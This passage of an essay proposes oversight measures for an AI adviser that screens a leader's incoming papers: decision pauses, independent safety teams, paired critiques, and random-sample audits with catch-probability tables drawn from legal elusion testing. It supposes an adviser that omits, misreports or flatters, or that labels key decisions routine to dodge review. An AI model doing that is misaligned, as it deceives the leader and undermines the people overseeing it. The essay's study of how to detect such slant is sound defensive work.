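Customers may also turn off features meant to slow users down. Police departments can set Axon's Draft One to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to test whether officers read their drafts. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies "wouldn't use" this setting.

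Requiring a pause before every decision would waste the time that AI saves. James Cicconi made 100 significant decisions in a day, and adding ten minutes to each would take almost 17 hours, while adding ten minutes to only the five most important would take 50 minutes. But somebody has to choose those five, and an AI adviser that sorts the decisions could let an important one skip the pause by labeling it routine.

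The third measure is to separate the people who improve the system from those who decide whether it is safe to use. Niu's example is an American health algorithm that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Outside researchers found that it gave sicker Black patients too low a priority as a result. A briefing system tuned to please the leader could fail similarly, since a leader may rate a flattering briefing highly. The safety team would need the power to block a release and a record of having used it, though the health case doesn't test whether this separation works.

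The fourth measure pairs each draft with a mandatory critique and records how someone settled the disagreement. Microsoft's Critique feature does half of this. GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it before the user gets it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* reports Microsoft's claim that this raised the product's score on a test of research quality by 13.8 percent. But the review improves the report before delivery, so a leader might never learn that the two models disagreed, whereas Niu wants the leader to see the objection.

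### Checking a random sample

Checking everything the adviser handles would take as long as doing without it, but an aide can check a random sample. Suppose the adviser misreports or wrongly leaves out 5 percent of incoming items. If the aide checks *n* random items, the chance of picking at least one that the adviser mishandled is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 percent for 20 items and 95 percent for 60.

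| Share of items distorted | Chance with 20 items | Chance with 60 items | Items needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.25% (one in 400) | 5% | 14% | 1,197 |

An aide takes three and a half hours to read 20 papers of 2,500 words each, and ten and a half hours to read 60. If the adviser distorted 5 percent of its papers, an aide who checked 20 a day would almost certainly come across a distorted one within a week. If it distorted only one paper in 400, the aide would have only a 63 percent chance of coming across one in 20 working days, and the leader might have made the decision by then.

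Someone other than the adviser has to draw the sample from a log of everything that arrived, recorded before the adviser touched it. An aide who samples the briefing instead can catch a misreported paper but not an omitted one.

The aide must then recognise a distortion, which is hard when the adviser has good reason to leave out most papers. If the aide recognises only half of the distortions, the chance of catching at least one falls from 64 to 40 percent with 20 items, and from 95 to 78 percent with 60.

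Lawyers already use this method, which they call elusion testing, to check searches of electronic records. In *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro describes a 2023 patent case in which Deal Genius had set aside 590,706 documents as irrelevant. The company checked 2,397 of them at random and found two that were relevant. That is only 0.08 percent, but at the same rate the full set would contain about 490 missed documents. Another search then found 28 documents, all relevant. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, ordered the company to review 50 more.

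ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* notes that sampling becomes burdensome when relevant documents are very rare. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* says reviewers become biased when they know everything in the sample has already been rejected. An office could avoid this bias by mixing in papers the adviser did forward, without telling the aide which they were.

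### The case for accepting wide coverage

Every measure described so far gives up some of what a good adviser offers, and the loss could be large. In the example of a million words a day, a human gatekeeper leaves more than nine-tenths unread. If the AI were restricted, in most cases nobody would read that material, and a warning from a junior inspector would be missed.

People also tend to make things worse when they overrule a good system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The AI was designed to be right 75 percent of the time, so random overrides on yes-or-no questions would have introduced three errors for every one they corrected. Participants did only somewhat better than that. Berger and colleagues also found that when people disagreed with the AI and the AI was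 right, they changed their answer only 34 percent of the time.

Human gatekeepers are not a safe alternative either. John Sununu had strong views and left no log of what he kept from Bush. An office can test an AI adviser on thousands of past papers before using it, correct its instructions for every instance at once, and replace it without a political fight. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy leader does better with a more attentive adviser, even though that adviser has more real authority. If the adviser behaves well, limiting its coverage mainly leaves the leader less informed.

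This is a strong argument for an adviser whose behaviour someone can check. Its weak point is that the evidence for trusting the adviser is an average over many questions, while a slant may affect only a few. A good record on 10,000 routine papers doesn't show how the system will treat a paper about its developer's tax bill. Wide coverage also means that the people who could have noticed a slant no longer can, if their briefings come from the same adviser. And a cap that the leader adopts only after finding a problem can't undo the damage from earlier advice, as Oberman showed.

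An office can get most of the benefits of an AI system by letting it read widely, and avoid most of the danger by not letting it write for everyone. For example, one system could search all incoming material for the leader, while the treasury secretary works from treasury papers and an aide checks 20 random items a day. This would take about half of one person's working day, plus the treasury's own reading.
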